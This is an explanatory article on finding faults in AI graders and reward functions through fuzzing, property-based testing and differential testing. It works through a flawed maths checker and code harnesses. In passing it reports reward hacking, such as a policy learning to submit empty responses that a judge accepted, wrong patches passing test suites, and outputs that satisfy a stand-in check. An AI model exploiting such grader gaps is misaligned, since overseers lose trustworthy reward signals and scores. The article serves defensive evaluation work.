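# Fuzzing, property-based testing and differential testing of AI graders and reward functions

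## What is a grader, and when does it mishandle a response?

A grader is a program or model that decides whether an AI system's output counts as correct. Developers use graders in benchmarks, where the verdicts add up to a published score, and in training, where each verdict becomes a reward. A grader is often a short piece of software, and it can misjudge particular outputs in ways its author never considered. Software engineers developed fuzzing, property-based testing and differential testing to find inputs that ordinary programs mishandle, and researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to graders.

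Grader errors matter most in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a standard way of training language models to reason about mathematics and code. The model in training, or policy, writes several responses to the same task. The grader gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the rewarded ones more probable. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, calculates a weight for each response by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the policy writes eight responses and the grader accepts two, each accepted response gets a weight of about +1.73 and each of the other six gets about −0.58. These weights are the same whether or not the accepted responses were right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of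 58 studies of grader errors, concludes that the algorithm amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

### Kinds of grader

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, normalises its notation, and tests whether it equals a reference solution, using string rules, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. Its input can be any string that the policy can write. One half, for example, can be written as 1/2, 0.5 or a LaTeX fraction. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found that one widely used library rejected a correct fraction because a full stop followed it.

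Validators for tool calls are similar to answer checkers. A tool call is a structured message, usually in JSON, that a model writes to make another program do something, such as send an email. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) lists kinds of messages that a carelessly written validator accepts: those with the required fields but the wrong values, those with extra fields, and those in which the same field occurs twice and the parser keeps only one of the two values.

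A test suite grades code by running it. The response is a program or a patch (a set of edits to an existing program), and the suite accepts it if every test passes. The space of possible responses is very large, and includes programs that loop forever, print the expected text without computing anything, return memorised outputs for known tests, or, where the set-up allows it, overwrite the tests. Proof checkers such as Lean are graders of the same kind. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, but, as Gupta and Joshi point out, that statement may not encode the problem its author had in mind.

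A language-model judge takes a response, instructions and often a reference answer, and produces a verdict. The response can be any text, and it sits in the same prompt as the instructions, so it can change how the judge grades. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found judges that sometimes accepted a lone opening brace as the answer to a maths problem.

### A small checker with a flaw

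A three-step maths checker is realistic but small enough to work through by hand. It tries the steps in order, accepts the response as soon as one succeeds, and rejects it if none does. The string step accepts a response that is identical to the reference. The numerical step accepts if both are numbers and they agree to within a relative tolerance of 1 in 10,000. The symbolic step accepts if a computer algebra system can show that the two expressions are equal. Xin audited four checkers, including one of this design, and the flaw described here comes from that audit.

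The numerical step exists for a good reason. Computers store most decimals inexactly, and a student who writes 0.6667 for two thirds deserves credit in most settings. Python's standard function for such comparisons, which Barker (2015), in *PEP 485*, proposed for the language, treats two numbers a and b as close when

|a − b| ≤ max(r × max(|a|, |b|), t)

where r is the relative tolerance and t an absolute tolerance, zero by default. Take r = 0.0001 and t = 0, as in the example checker.

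Suppose the right answer is 100 and the response is 101. The difference is 1 and the rule allows only 0.0001 × 101 = 0.0101, so the numerical step does not accept the response. The symbolic step requires a difference of 0, so the checker correctly rejects the response. If the right answer is 10,000 and the response is 10,001, the difference is still 1, but the rule now allows 0.0001 × 10,001 = 1.0001, so the checker wrongly accepts the response.

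The allowance grows with the size of the answer. Ten objects can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and if that is the correct answer, the checker accepts every whole number within 362 of it. A tolerance that suits rounded decimals is wrong for counting problems. Barker set the default for r at one in a billion, which rejects 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000, and warned that the right value depends entirely on the use.

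The symbolic step is exact and would have distinguished 10,001 from 10,000, but the checker never runs it because the numerical step has already accepted the response. When a checker stops at the first acceptance, adding a step can only enlarge the set of accepted responses. An engineer who adds a step to accept correct answers in unusual notation may therefore also let in wrong answers, which later steps cannot reject.

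### False acceptance and false rejection

Ray writes A(c) for the grader's verdict on a response c and T(c) for the truth about it, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A false acceptance is a response with A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0, such as 10,001 above. A false rejection has A(c) = 0 and T(c) = 1. Most papers call the two errors false positives and false negatives. The rates have different denominators:

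false-acceptance rate = wrong responses accepted ÷ all wrong responses

false-rejection rate = correct responses rejected ÷ all correct responses

Many papers report precision and recall instead. Recall is one minus the false-rejection rate. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and converting it to a false-acceptance rate requires knowing how many of the responses were wrong. For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are correct, and a checker accepts 774 of the correct ones and 7 of the wrong ones. Its precision is 774/781, or 99.1%, but its false-acceptance rate is 7/100, or 7%.

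Someone also has to decide what T(c) means. A lucky guess is correct if the task is only to reach the right number, but Gupta and Joshi note that it is a false acceptance if the designer wanted valid reasoning, and no improvement to the comparison of final answers will remove it. The reference solution can also be wrong, and then even a perfect comparison gives the wrong verdict. In one study from their survey, 16.4% of a set of supposedly wrong answers were correct, because the references were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

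Sometimes a grader returns no verdict because it crashes on the response or runs out of time. Xin counts these cases separately. Otherwise, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would have a false-acceptance rate of zero. In training, the effect depends on how the surrounding code handles a missing verdict. If it assigns a reward of 0, a correct response that crashes the grader becomes a false rejection.

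### Which way graders err

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four collections of maths problems, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the reference. Human annotators who relabelled a sample agreed closely with GPT-4o, so the labels are a fair stand-in for T(c). They then ran three open-source checkers on one strong model's answers. Precision was about 99% or higher throughout. The weakest checker had an average recall of 86%, meaning it rejected 14% of correct answers, and the best had about 93%. On the hardest collection, the weakest checker's recall fell to 78%, and on a set of general science questions, recall ranged from 35% to 58% across the three checkers.

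The rejected answers were often ordinary. A checker rejected 45° where the reference was π/4, and rejected a written-out formula for the number of ways to choose four things from n because the reference used the compact symbol. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult questions that only stronger models can solve, because the answers to those questions tend to take forms that the rules do not cover.

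How often a checker wrongly rejects responses depends heavily on the form of the answers. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that its own rule-based cascade wrongly rejected about 8.7% of graded responses, counting cases where the reference answer was defective, but only 0.7% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number. The cascade seldom accepted a wrong answer; a frontier model acting as second judge overruled an acceptance in 1 of 997 cases.

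Test suites tend to err by accepting wrong programs, since a finite set of tests leaves most of a program's behaviour unexamined. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which an automated attacker got a known-incorrect patch past the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. That figure is the share of tasks where the attacker found a gap, not the share of wrong patches that the suites accept. Tests written by language models erred by rejecting correct patches instead. In the same audit, 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the reference patch.

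Language-model judges lean towards accepting as well, though not all learned graders do. The survey gives these rates, the first two from a single study on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Grader | Tested on | False-rejection rate | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model | Correct answers and artificially corrupted ones | 39.2% | 2.0% |

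Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a grader checks and who built it than on the grader's family. The default verdict explains part of this pattern. An answer checker rejects a response unless some rule establishes equality, so gaps in its rules cause false rejections, whereas a test suite accepts unless some test fails, so gaps in its tests cause false acceptances. A checker's rules can also cause false acceptances when they check only a stand-in for the task. On one logic benchmark, models were supposed to work out a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted for particular cases. One model listed labels without finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

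These averages describe only the responses that a team collected. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so a team that tried the example checker only on AIME problems would never see it accept an answer that was off by one, no matter how many responses it graded. The checker would still accept such answers on any task whose correct answer is 10,000 or more, and could reward a policy in training for them. Finding these errors takes a deliberate search and a way to recognise them.

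### The test oracle problem

Recognising the error is the harder part. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as any procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and the test oracle problem as the difficulty of obtaining one. According to the paper, researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically but had paid much less attention to checking the resulting behaviour, which remained a bottleneck.

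A crash or a memory violation is almost always a fault, whatever the program was meant to compute, so a tester can recognize one without a specification of the program. Barr and colleagues call this an implicit oracle and use it to explain why fuzzing succeeds. A fuzzer can generate random inputs in bulk and report those that crash the program, because almost no input should cause a crash.

A false acceptance leaves no such trace. Given 10,001, the example checker converts two strings to numbers, subtracts one from the other, compares the result with the allowance and returns 1. It raises no exception and does not hang, and the training log records a success. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes could generate 10,001 repeatedly without reporting a problem.

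Testing a grader is also awkward because a grader is already a test oracle, with the policy's responses as the behaviour under test, so testing it requires a second oracle. Barr and colleagues define ground truth as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, which they say nobody can know except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if ground truth confirms everything it accepts, and complete if it accepts everything that ground truth confirms. A sound grader therefore makes no false acceptances, and a complete one makes no false rejections. If a perfect source of T(c) existed and were practical to run, developers would use it as the grader and would have no grading errors to look for.

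Testers get around this with partial oracles, which give T(c) for only some responses. For example, adding 1 to a reference answer of 10,000 produces a response that is known to be wrong without anyone marking it. A stricter grader can also stand in for T(c). Ray uses one this way, but cautions that it is a proxy and proves nothing about correctness. Human review is the fallback, and its cost limits how many responses a search can examine.

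Coverage-guided fuzzing mutates responses and keeps those that execute grader code that no earlier response reached, but it needs another source for T(c). Property-based testing generates many responses under a rule that sets what the verdict should be, or how it should change, and reports any response whose verdict breaks the rule. Differential testing gives the same response to two graders and reports disagreements, where at least one verdict must be wrong.

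## How does coverage-guided fuzzing search for inputs, and what can it find in a grader?

Michał Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which made coverage-guided fuzzing popular, in 2013. libFuzzer, part of the LLVM compiler project, applies the same idea to a single function, which it calls many times inside one process. Google released Atheris in 2020 to bring libFuzzer to Python, the usual language for answer checkers.

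### The search loop

*Technical Details*, from AFL++, the community project that now develops AFL, describes the loop in the original AFL. The current tool differs in many details. The tester first supplies a seed corpus, a set of sample inputs. LLVM's *libFuzzer* manual recommends a varied mix of valid and invalid inputs. For an answer checker, the corpus might hold a few dozen responses, including whole numbers, fractions, LaTeX expressions, an empty string and an unclosed brace.

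The fuzzer takes one input from the corpus and mutates it. AFL begins with systematic edits. It flips bits one after another, adds and subtracts small integers, and writes in values that often cause trouble, such as 0, 1 and the largest value of a standard integer type. Then it stacks random edits, inserting and deleting blocks and joining pieces of two inputs. The tester can also supply a dictionary of tokens, such as the LaTeX command for a fraction, so the fuzzer does not have to assemble them letter by letter.

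Next, the fuzzer runs the program on the mutated input. The program is an instrumented copy, which means that the compiler has inserted a few extra instructions at every branch point. AFL gives each of these locations a random number. When execution arrives at a location, the inserted code does the following, where XOR is the bitwise exclusive-or:

index = current XOR previous

table[index] = table[index] + 1

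previous = current, shifted right by one bit

The table therefore counts transitions from one location to the next. A run that goes A, B, C, D, E leaves a different record from one that goes A, B, D, C, E, although both visit the same five locations. Without the shift, XOR would give the same index for A to B as for B to A. The table has only 65,536 entries, so transitions sometimes share one. In a program with 2,000 branches, about 1.5% of transitions do.

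AFL then compares the run with everything it has recorded so far and adds the input to the corpus if the run contains a new transition. It also adds the input if the number of times a transition occurred falls in a new range for that transition. The ranges are 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more, so a loop that runs twice where it had always run once counts as new behaviour, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not. AFL discards inputs that add neither a new transition nor a new range, even if the run as a whole followed a route that no earlier run took. If it kept an input for every new route, the corpus would grow out of control, because a program with loops has practically unlimited routes. For most programs, the corpus ends up with between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. AFL saves an input separately, as a finding, if it crashes the program or exceeds a time limit.

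The last step before the loop repeats is to choose which input to mutate next. Later inputs often cover everything their ancestors covered, so giving each input equal time would be wasteful. For each transition, AFL picks an input that reaches it, preferring short running times and small files. From these it builds a favoured set that still covers every transition, usually a fifth to a tenth of the corpus. While new favoured inputs are waiting, AFL skips 99% of the others.

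### Why this reaches deep code

LLVM's manual includes a toy function that crashes only if its input starts with the three characters "HI!". Random bytes would match those characters about once in 16.8 million (256³) attempts. A coverage-guided fuzzer can find the characters one at a time. An input that starts with H executes a branch that no earlier input executed, so the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further to find the I, then the exclamation mark. If each character takes about 256 guesses, all three take about 768. LLVM's sample log, which starts from an empty corpus, records new coverage at inputs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696 before the crash.

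An experiment with GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to files, shows the same effect at a realistic scale. Zalewski started each run from a dummy text file that was not a list of edits. With blind mutation, the fuzzer reached 265 transitions, and its best input contained the first four bytes of a valid list. With AFL's guidance and a comparable number of cycles, it reached 2,597 transitions, nearly ten times as many, and produced a list with four complete chunks of edits. When it recorded only which blocks of code had run, and not the transitions between them, it reached 1,130. The result covers one program, and Zalewski, who ran the test, also wrote AFL.

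Coverage-guided fuzzing can work towards a hard condition step by step only if the program has a branch for each step. If a program compares a whole word at once, an input with only the first letter right reaches no new branch. libFuzzer partly solves this by intercepting comparisons and using the compared values to guide its mutations, but this doesn't help when the input is scrambled before the comparison. The documentation for the current version of Atheris, *atheris 3.1.0* (Bitshift, 2026), gives the example of a function that decompresses its input and fails if the result is a particular two-letter word. Ordinary mutation corrupts the compressed data, and in the sample log the fuzzer tries more than four million inputs without any new coverage. With a custom mutator that decompresses the data, changes it and compresses it again, the fuzzer finds the failure in seconds.

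### Fuzzing a Python grader

Atheris has to give libFuzzer coverage data that Python does not produce on its own. Google's *How the Atheris Python Fuzzer Works* (2020) explains that libFuzzer is designed for programs whose amount of code is known at startup, but a Python program can load more code at any time. Atheris therefore registers a block of made-up code addresses and assigns one to each Python line the first time that line runs. If the addresses run out, it registers another block.

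The tester writes a harness, a short function that turns the fuzzer's bytes into a call to the grader. A harness for the example checker could look like this:

```python
import sys
import atheris

with atheris.instrument_imports():
    import grader

@atheris.instrument_func
def test_one_input(data):
    values = atheris.FuzzedDataProvider(data)
    reference = values.ConsumeIntInRange(0, 10_000_000)
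    response = reference + 1
    accepted = grader.check(str(response), str(reference))
    assert not accepted, (reference, response)

atheris.Setup(sys.argv, test_one_input)
atheris.Fuzz()
```

The import block adds coverage recording to the grader as Python loads it. The data provider is a structured generator that converts raw bytes into values of a requested kind, here a whole number that serves as the reference. Without this conversion, the bytes would seldom form a number, and the campaign would spend most of its time in the code that rejects malformed text. The harness then adds 1 to the reference to make the response, so every response is wrong.

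The assertion supplies the missing test oracle. If the checker accepts the wrong response, the assertion fails and Python raises an exception. Atheris reports any uncaught exception as a failure, so it now reports the false acceptance just as it would a crash.

### Which grader faults it suits

Coverage-guided fuzzing suits the parts of a grader that parse text. An answer checker's code for extracting and normalising the final answer has many branches for special cases, and its author can easily forget that a response may be empty or contain two final answers. Bitshift's documentation describes an experimental option that reports regular-expression checks to the fuzzer, which is useful because many checkers extract answers with regular expressions. The fuzzer can detect uncaught exceptions in this code without the tester having to write an assertion.

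Fuzzing can also find inputs that make a grader time out. If a checker evaluates powers exactly, the seven characters 9\*\*9\*\*9 make it compute a number with about 370 million digits. libFuzzer treats a slow input as a failure, but its default limit is 20 minutes. A tester should set the limit to the time the training code allows per response, since a response that takes one minute to check may already go ungraded in training. The default memory limit of 2,048 megabytes may need the same adjustment.

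Mutations that copy blocks of an input can produce tool calls with repeated fields, one of the faults on Ray's list, and a structured generator can produce them deliberately. Detecting this fault requires an assertion, because Python's standard JSON parser keeps the last value of a repeated field without raising an exception. The harness therefore has to parse the message itself, with a setting that exposes repeated fields, and fail if the grader accepts a message that contains any.

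The harness should count errors separately from rejections, as Xin does, and catch only the exceptions that the grader raises on purpose for malformed input. It has to catch those because libFuzzer normally stops at the first failure. Catching every exception and recording a rejection can hide a false acceptance. Suppose the correct answer is $10,000, the response is $10,001, and the checker's number parser crashes on the dollar sign. The harness would record a correct rejection, even though the correct answer with a dollar sign would crash the parser too. Once an engineer changes the parser to strip dollar signs, the wrong answer reaches the numerical step, which accepts it.

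Some graders are poor targets for coverage-guided fuzzing. LLVM recommends libFuzzer for code that takes small inputs and runs in under 10 milliseconds, such as text parsers and regular-expression matchers, and advises making the code as deterministic as possible. A test suite that starts a fresh container for every patch is far too slow for millions of runs. A language-model judge is also slow, and it runs much the same code whatever the response contains, so researchers have proposed separate coverage measures for neural networks.

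### Why coverage cannot show a missing check

The example checker's tolerance fault is a harder case. A normal campaign includes correct responses as well as wrong ones, and three of them are enough to show the problem:

| Reference | Response | Numerical step | Verdict | New branch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | Accepts | Right | Yes |
| 100 | 101 | Does not accept | Right | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | Accepts | Wrong | No |

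After the first two responses, the fuzzer has covered both outcomes of the numerical step. The third response is the important one, but it executes the same branches as the first, so the fuzzer discards it. The fuzzer also has nothing to guide it toward that response. In the HI! example, it added an input with the right first letter to the corpus. Here, a reference of 5,000 or 9,000 is closer to the fault than a reference of 100, but the fuzzer doesn't keep it because it executes no new code.

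The harness above would still find the fault, probably within moments, because 99.9% of the range from which its generator draws references lies at or above 10,000, and its assertion recognises the error. Blind sampling from the same range would work just as well. If the tester had set the range to 0–999 to match AIME answers, the assertion could never fail. The coverage report would show that the numerical step had never accepted anything, but the tester could fill that gap by adding a correct response such as 100.0, which would complete the report without exposing the fault.

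libFuzzer does have an optional signal that goes beyond branches. With its value profile switched on, it counts the bits in which two compared values differ, and treats a count that it has not met before at that comparison as new coverage. This can draw a campaign towards unfamiliar numbers, though LLVM warns that it may halve the speed and multiply the size of the corpus. It is unlikely to help much here. Google describes how Atheris reports comparisons between strings and between integers, whereas the tolerance rule compares floating-point numbers. Python's standard function for the rule also runs as compiled C code, which Atheris can follow only if someone has built that code with instrumentation. And even a perfect record of compared values would not show which acceptances are wrong.

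The checker is faulty because it lacks a line requiring exact equality when the reference is a whole number. Coverage records which code was executed, so it cannot reveal a missing line. Full coverage means only that the responses exercised every check the author thought of. A tool-call validator that confirms the required fields are present but never looks at their values has the same problem. Adding the missing check would give the fuzzer a new branch to cover, but it would also fix the fault.

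### How well coverage predicts bug finding

A test cannot reveal a fault in code it never executes, so low coverage is always a warning. Researchers disagree about how much high coverage is worth.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 test suites by randomly sampling the developers' own tests for five large Java systems. They made thousands of mutants of each system, which are copies with one small change such as a reversed condition, and measured what share of the mutants each suite detected. When they ignored suite size, coverage correlated strongly with detection (rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.95). When they compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlations were low to moderate, and for Joda Time, a date-handling library, the correlation practically disappeared. They attribute the stronger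 correlations to suite size, because larger suites both cover more code and detect more faults.

They also measured what share of the mutants in the code a suite executed were detected by that suite, which is closer to the problem with graders. For HSQLDB, a database, this share tended to fall as coverage rose (correlation −0.35). The suites with more coverage ran a lot of extra code but detected few of the mutants in it.

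Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, dispute the comparison at fixed size. They argue that size is not a confounding variable and that sorting random suites into groups of equal size is unrealistic. Suites normally grow as developers write tests for more of the program, so small suites with high coverage and large suites with low coverage hardly exist. They also cite a 2014 study of 250 Java projects that found a strong correlation between coverage and detected mutants across projects. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether a developer should write tests to raise coverage, but it doesn't show that coverage measures how carefully a suite checks the code it runs.

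These studies concern tests that people wrote. The largest experiment on fuzzers is in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, in which Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) tested 10 fuzzers on 24 C programs. They ran each fuzzer on each program 20 times, for 23 hours each time, which took about 13 years of processor time in total. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports. Two engineers removed the duplicates, which left 235 distinct bugs. As a run covered more branches, it also found more bugs, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. But the fuzzer with the most coverage often did not find the most bugs. Rankings of the fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found agreed only moderately, at 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement.

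They explain that reaching code is often not enough to trigger a bug in it, because the program must also be in a particular state. They add that a fuzzer may keep finding bugs after its coverage stops growing. In an earlier study they cite, random testing found more than half of its bugs in the last two thirds of the campaign, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%. A flat coverage curve is therefore a poor reason to stop fuzzing, which is partly why there are statistical methods for estimating what a campaign has not yet seen.

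In July 2026, Böhme and three co-authors revised part of this account in *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They suspected that the moderate agreement came from noise in the bug counts. They split a collection of test programs into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They did this with the 2022 data, from Google's FuzzBench platform, and with Magma, a collection of programs to which its creators had added 138 known bugs.

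| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | Agreement, FuzzBench | Agreement, Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| By coverage | By coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| By bugs found | By bugs found | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| By coverage | By bugs found | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, ranking fuzzers by the bugs they found in one half of the programs barely predicted their ranking by bugs in the other half, and ranking them by coverage predicted it better. On Magma, the two rankings predicted about equally well. Bugs are rare, so one or two lucky finds can change a ranking, whereas every campaign covers thousands of branches. Coverage is therefore a sensible way to choose between fuzzers, but comparing fuzzers cannot show how many faults remain in a particular program after the best fuzzer has finished.

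The bugs in these experiments also differ from false acceptances in how they are detected. In the fuzzing studies, an automatic detector of memory errors or a marker planted beside each known bug flagged the bugs. In the Java studies, the developers' own tests flagged them. Nothing flags a grader's wrong verdict unless the tester writes an assertion to check for it, and the quality of that assertion may matter more than coverage.

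### The evidence on graders

No published study appears to have run an instrumented coverage-guided fuzzer on a reward function. Ray's study of verifier fuzzing comes closest, but its search does not use coverage. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its results on other software.

That evidence is good for crashes and hangs. LLVM's list of projects in which libFuzzer has found bugs includes Python, the regular-expression library PCRE and the XML parser libxml2. Google reported in 2020 that its staff had written more than 50 Python fuzzers with Atheris and its predecessor. Answer checkers are made of similar parts, namely number parsers, regular expressions and often a LaTeX parser. It is fair to expect similar faults in them, but nobody has measured how common those faults are.

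The inference is much weaker for false acceptances. A harness like the one above can find them, but mainly because of its generator and assertion, and coverage feedback might add little. A team could test this with little effort by running one harness on a set of known-faulty checkers, with and without coverage feedback, and counting the false acceptances each campaign finds in the same number of runs. Feedback would probably help most where a fault lies behind several layers of parsing, and least where the faulty step accepts right and wrong answers through the same code path, as with the tolerance.

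## Which properties can a grader be tested against?

The Atheris harness relies on its generator and assertion to catch the tolerance fault. Property-based testing uses the same two parts and makes coverage optional. The tester writes a generator that produces inputs of some kind and a property, which is a statement in code that should hold for every input of that kind. The tool then looks for an input that breaks the property.

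### Generators, properties and shrinking

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced property-based testing for the programming language Haskell. One of its examples tests a function that reverses lists. Joining two lists and reversing the result should give the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. QuickCheck generated 100 random cases, and the law held in all of them, without anyone having to supply the correct reversal of any list. When the law was written with the reversed lists joined in the wrong order, the tool returned a counterexample after one test, the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

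Passing 100 tests can mean very little, though. Claessen and Hughes also tested the law that inserting an element into a sorted list leaves it sorted. QuickCheck generated random lists, discarded the unsorted ones, and reported success on 100 cases. But 81 of the 100 lists had no more than one element, because a short list is much more likely to be sorted by chance. In a larger program that matched symbolic expressions, over 95% of the test cases were of one easy kind. Claessen and Hughes warn of a "false sense of security", which they addressed by writing a generator that builds suitable inputs directly.

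Grader tests can have the same problem. If a tester draws random pairs of expressions and keeps only the equal ones, most of the remaining pairs will be trivial, such as 0 and 0. Drawing one expression and rewriting it into an equal one is much better.

In Python, the usual tool is Hypothesis, which also tries 100 inputs by default. When an input breaks a property, Hypothesis shrinks it, meaning it searches for a simpler input that still breaks the property. Randomly generated failing inputs are often long and full of irrelevant detail, so shrinking can save a lot of debugging. The idea goes back to Andy Gill, an early QuickCheck user, who added a function that lists smaller versions of a failing value for the tool to try.

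Hypothesis instead shrinks an input by simplifying the sequence of random choices that the generator made and running the generator again (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020, *Test-case reduction via test-case generation*). Every smaller case is therefore one that the generator could have produced. This matters when two parts of an input have to fit together. If a tool shrank a reference of 52,318 and a response of 52,319 separately, it could arrive at two equal numbers, which a checker is right to accept. Hypothesis shrinks the reference, and the generator recalculates the response from it.

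### Relations between verdicts

A property has to be checkable without a perfect source of the right answer. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to do this in *Metamorphic Testing*. They started from the idea that a passing test is still useful, because the tester can derive new tests from it.

A metamorphic relation is a rule that links a program's outputs for two or more related inputs. Suppose a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large road network reports a route of length 34 from c to a. It is hard to confirm that no shorter route exists. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route from a to c must also have length 34, so the tester runs the program again with the ends swapped. If the lengths differ, at least one of them is wrong.

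The paper also gives a small example in which a buggy search program looks up 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly returns position 6. The follow-up tests look up the neighbours, 18 and 40, which should be at positions 5 and 7. The program finds neither, because it skips an element whenever it moves to the right half of the list. The first test passed only because the program did not skip 25.

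For a grader, the input is a response and the output is a verdict. Adding a space to the end of a maths answer should not change the verdict. This relation can be tested even when nobody knows whether the answer is correct, but the test is weak. A violation shows that one of the two verdicts is wrong without showing which, and a grader that gives both versions the same wrong verdict still passes.

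A test is stronger when it starts from the reference solution, because the relation then determines whether the new response is correct, and the tester can tell which way the grader erred. For example, if 1/2 is the right answer, then 1/2 followed by a space is also right, so a grader that rejects it has made a false rejection.

### Six properties of a grader

These ideas lead to a short list of properties that apply to almost any grader with a reference solution:

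| Property | Example for a maths checker | A violation is |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts the reference answer | Reference 1/2, response 1/2 | A false rejection |
| It accepts rewrites that preserve the meaning | Reference 1/2, response 1/2 with a line break after it | A false rejection |
| It rejects edits that change the meaning | Reference 10,000, response 10,001 | A false acceptance |
| It rejects an empty response | Reference 7, response blank | A false acceptance |
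| It repeats its verdict | The same response, graded twice | An error in one of the two verdicts |
| It returns a verdict on every input | A response with an unclosed brace | A missing verdict |

The first property is that a grader should accept its own reference answers. Graders can fail even this seemingly obvious test. Xin cites a figure from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, that one evaluation harness accepted only about 94% of its reference answers. The test cases don't need to be written, because every problem in the dataset already comes with one.

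An empty response is the easiest one for a policy to produce. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty responses. These made up 88% of the judge's false acceptances. It would have been worth testing the judge on empty responses before training. Such a test should cover many problems, because a judge may accept an empty response on some and reject it on others.

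A checker with no randomness can still give different verdicts on the same response. If it stops a symbolic comparison after five seconds, a comparison that takes four seconds on an idle machine may time out on a busy one. Training clusters are usually busy, so a tester should check that repeated verdicts agree under realistic load.

The list needs both kinds of property because a grader that accepts everything satisfies the first two, and one that rejects everything satisfies the third and fourth.

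Edits that are supposed to change the meaning also need care, because some leave the answer correct. Flipping the sign of an answer makes it wrong unless the answer is 0. Swapping two numbers makes an ordered pair wrong but leaves a set unchanged. A test that overlooks such cases will report correct verdicts as false acceptances.

The same properties apply to other graders, but the rewrites differ. A validator for tool calls should give the same verdict when the fields of a message change order, and should reject the message when the recipient of an email changes. A test suite should still pass a program after someone adds a comment to the program.

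### The generator's range

The third property takes a few lines of Hypothesis:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st
import grader

@given(st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=999))
def test_off_by_one_is_rejected(reference):
    response = reference + 1
    assert not grader.check(str(response), str(reference))
```

The `@given` line makes Hypothesis draw whole numbers from 0 to 999, the AIME range. As with the Atheris harness, testing only this range misses the fault, however many inputs the tool tries.

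The smallest reference that does is 9,999. The response is then 10,000, and because the tolerance rule uses the larger of the two numbers, it allows a difference of exactly 1. Moving the upper limit of the range a little has a large effect. The last column below assumes that every number in the range is equally likely:

| Range of references | References that expose the fault | Chance that 100 draws include one |
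|---|---|---|
| 0 to 999 | None | 0% |
| 0 to 10,000 | 2 of 10,001 | 2% |
| 0 to 10,100 | 102 of 10,101 | 64% |
| 0 to 20,000 | 10,002 of 20,001 | Almost 100% |

According to the documentation page *Domain and distribution*, Hypothesis' integer generator favours the ends of the range and mixes numbers of different lengths, rather than drawing all numbers with equal probability. Hypothesis would therefore probably try 10,000 in the second row and find the fault. It also collects constants from the source code under test, but the constant in the example checker, 0.0001, would not obviously lead it to 10,000.

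If the tester removes both limits, the fault is easy to find. The first four numbers in the library's introductory example are 0, −18,588, −672,780,074 and 32,616. The second breaks the property because the response to a reference of −18,588 is −18,587, and the rule allows a difference of about 1.86. Hypothesis would then shrink the failure, most likely to 9,999, which is much more informative than −18,588. An engineer who sees the checker fail at 9,999 and pass at 9,998 will soon suspect a tolerance of one part in 10,000.

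The two libraries' designers disagree about whether testers should control how often each kind of input appears. Claessen and Hughes gave testers this control because a tool cannot determine which inputs matter for a given program. Hypothesis lets testers choose only which inputs are possible. According to its documentation, people concentrate on the bugs they already suspect. The documentation recommends using the most general generator for which the property should hold.

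For graders, the Hypothesis advice is the safer default, because a team may later use an AIME checker on other problems. But the tester no longer knows how thoroughly the 100 inputs cover any region, and that coverage can change between releases. In January 2026, for example, Hypothesis began to generate powers of two more often. A team that wants to report how many large references it tried should count them itself.

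### An audit of four checkers

Xin applied the properties of acceptance and rejection to four maths checkers. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, Hugging Face's library for comparing answers. One used LaTeX extraction, which is the default, and the other accepted only plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math line of models, and the fourth was a cascade with the same three steps as the example checker.

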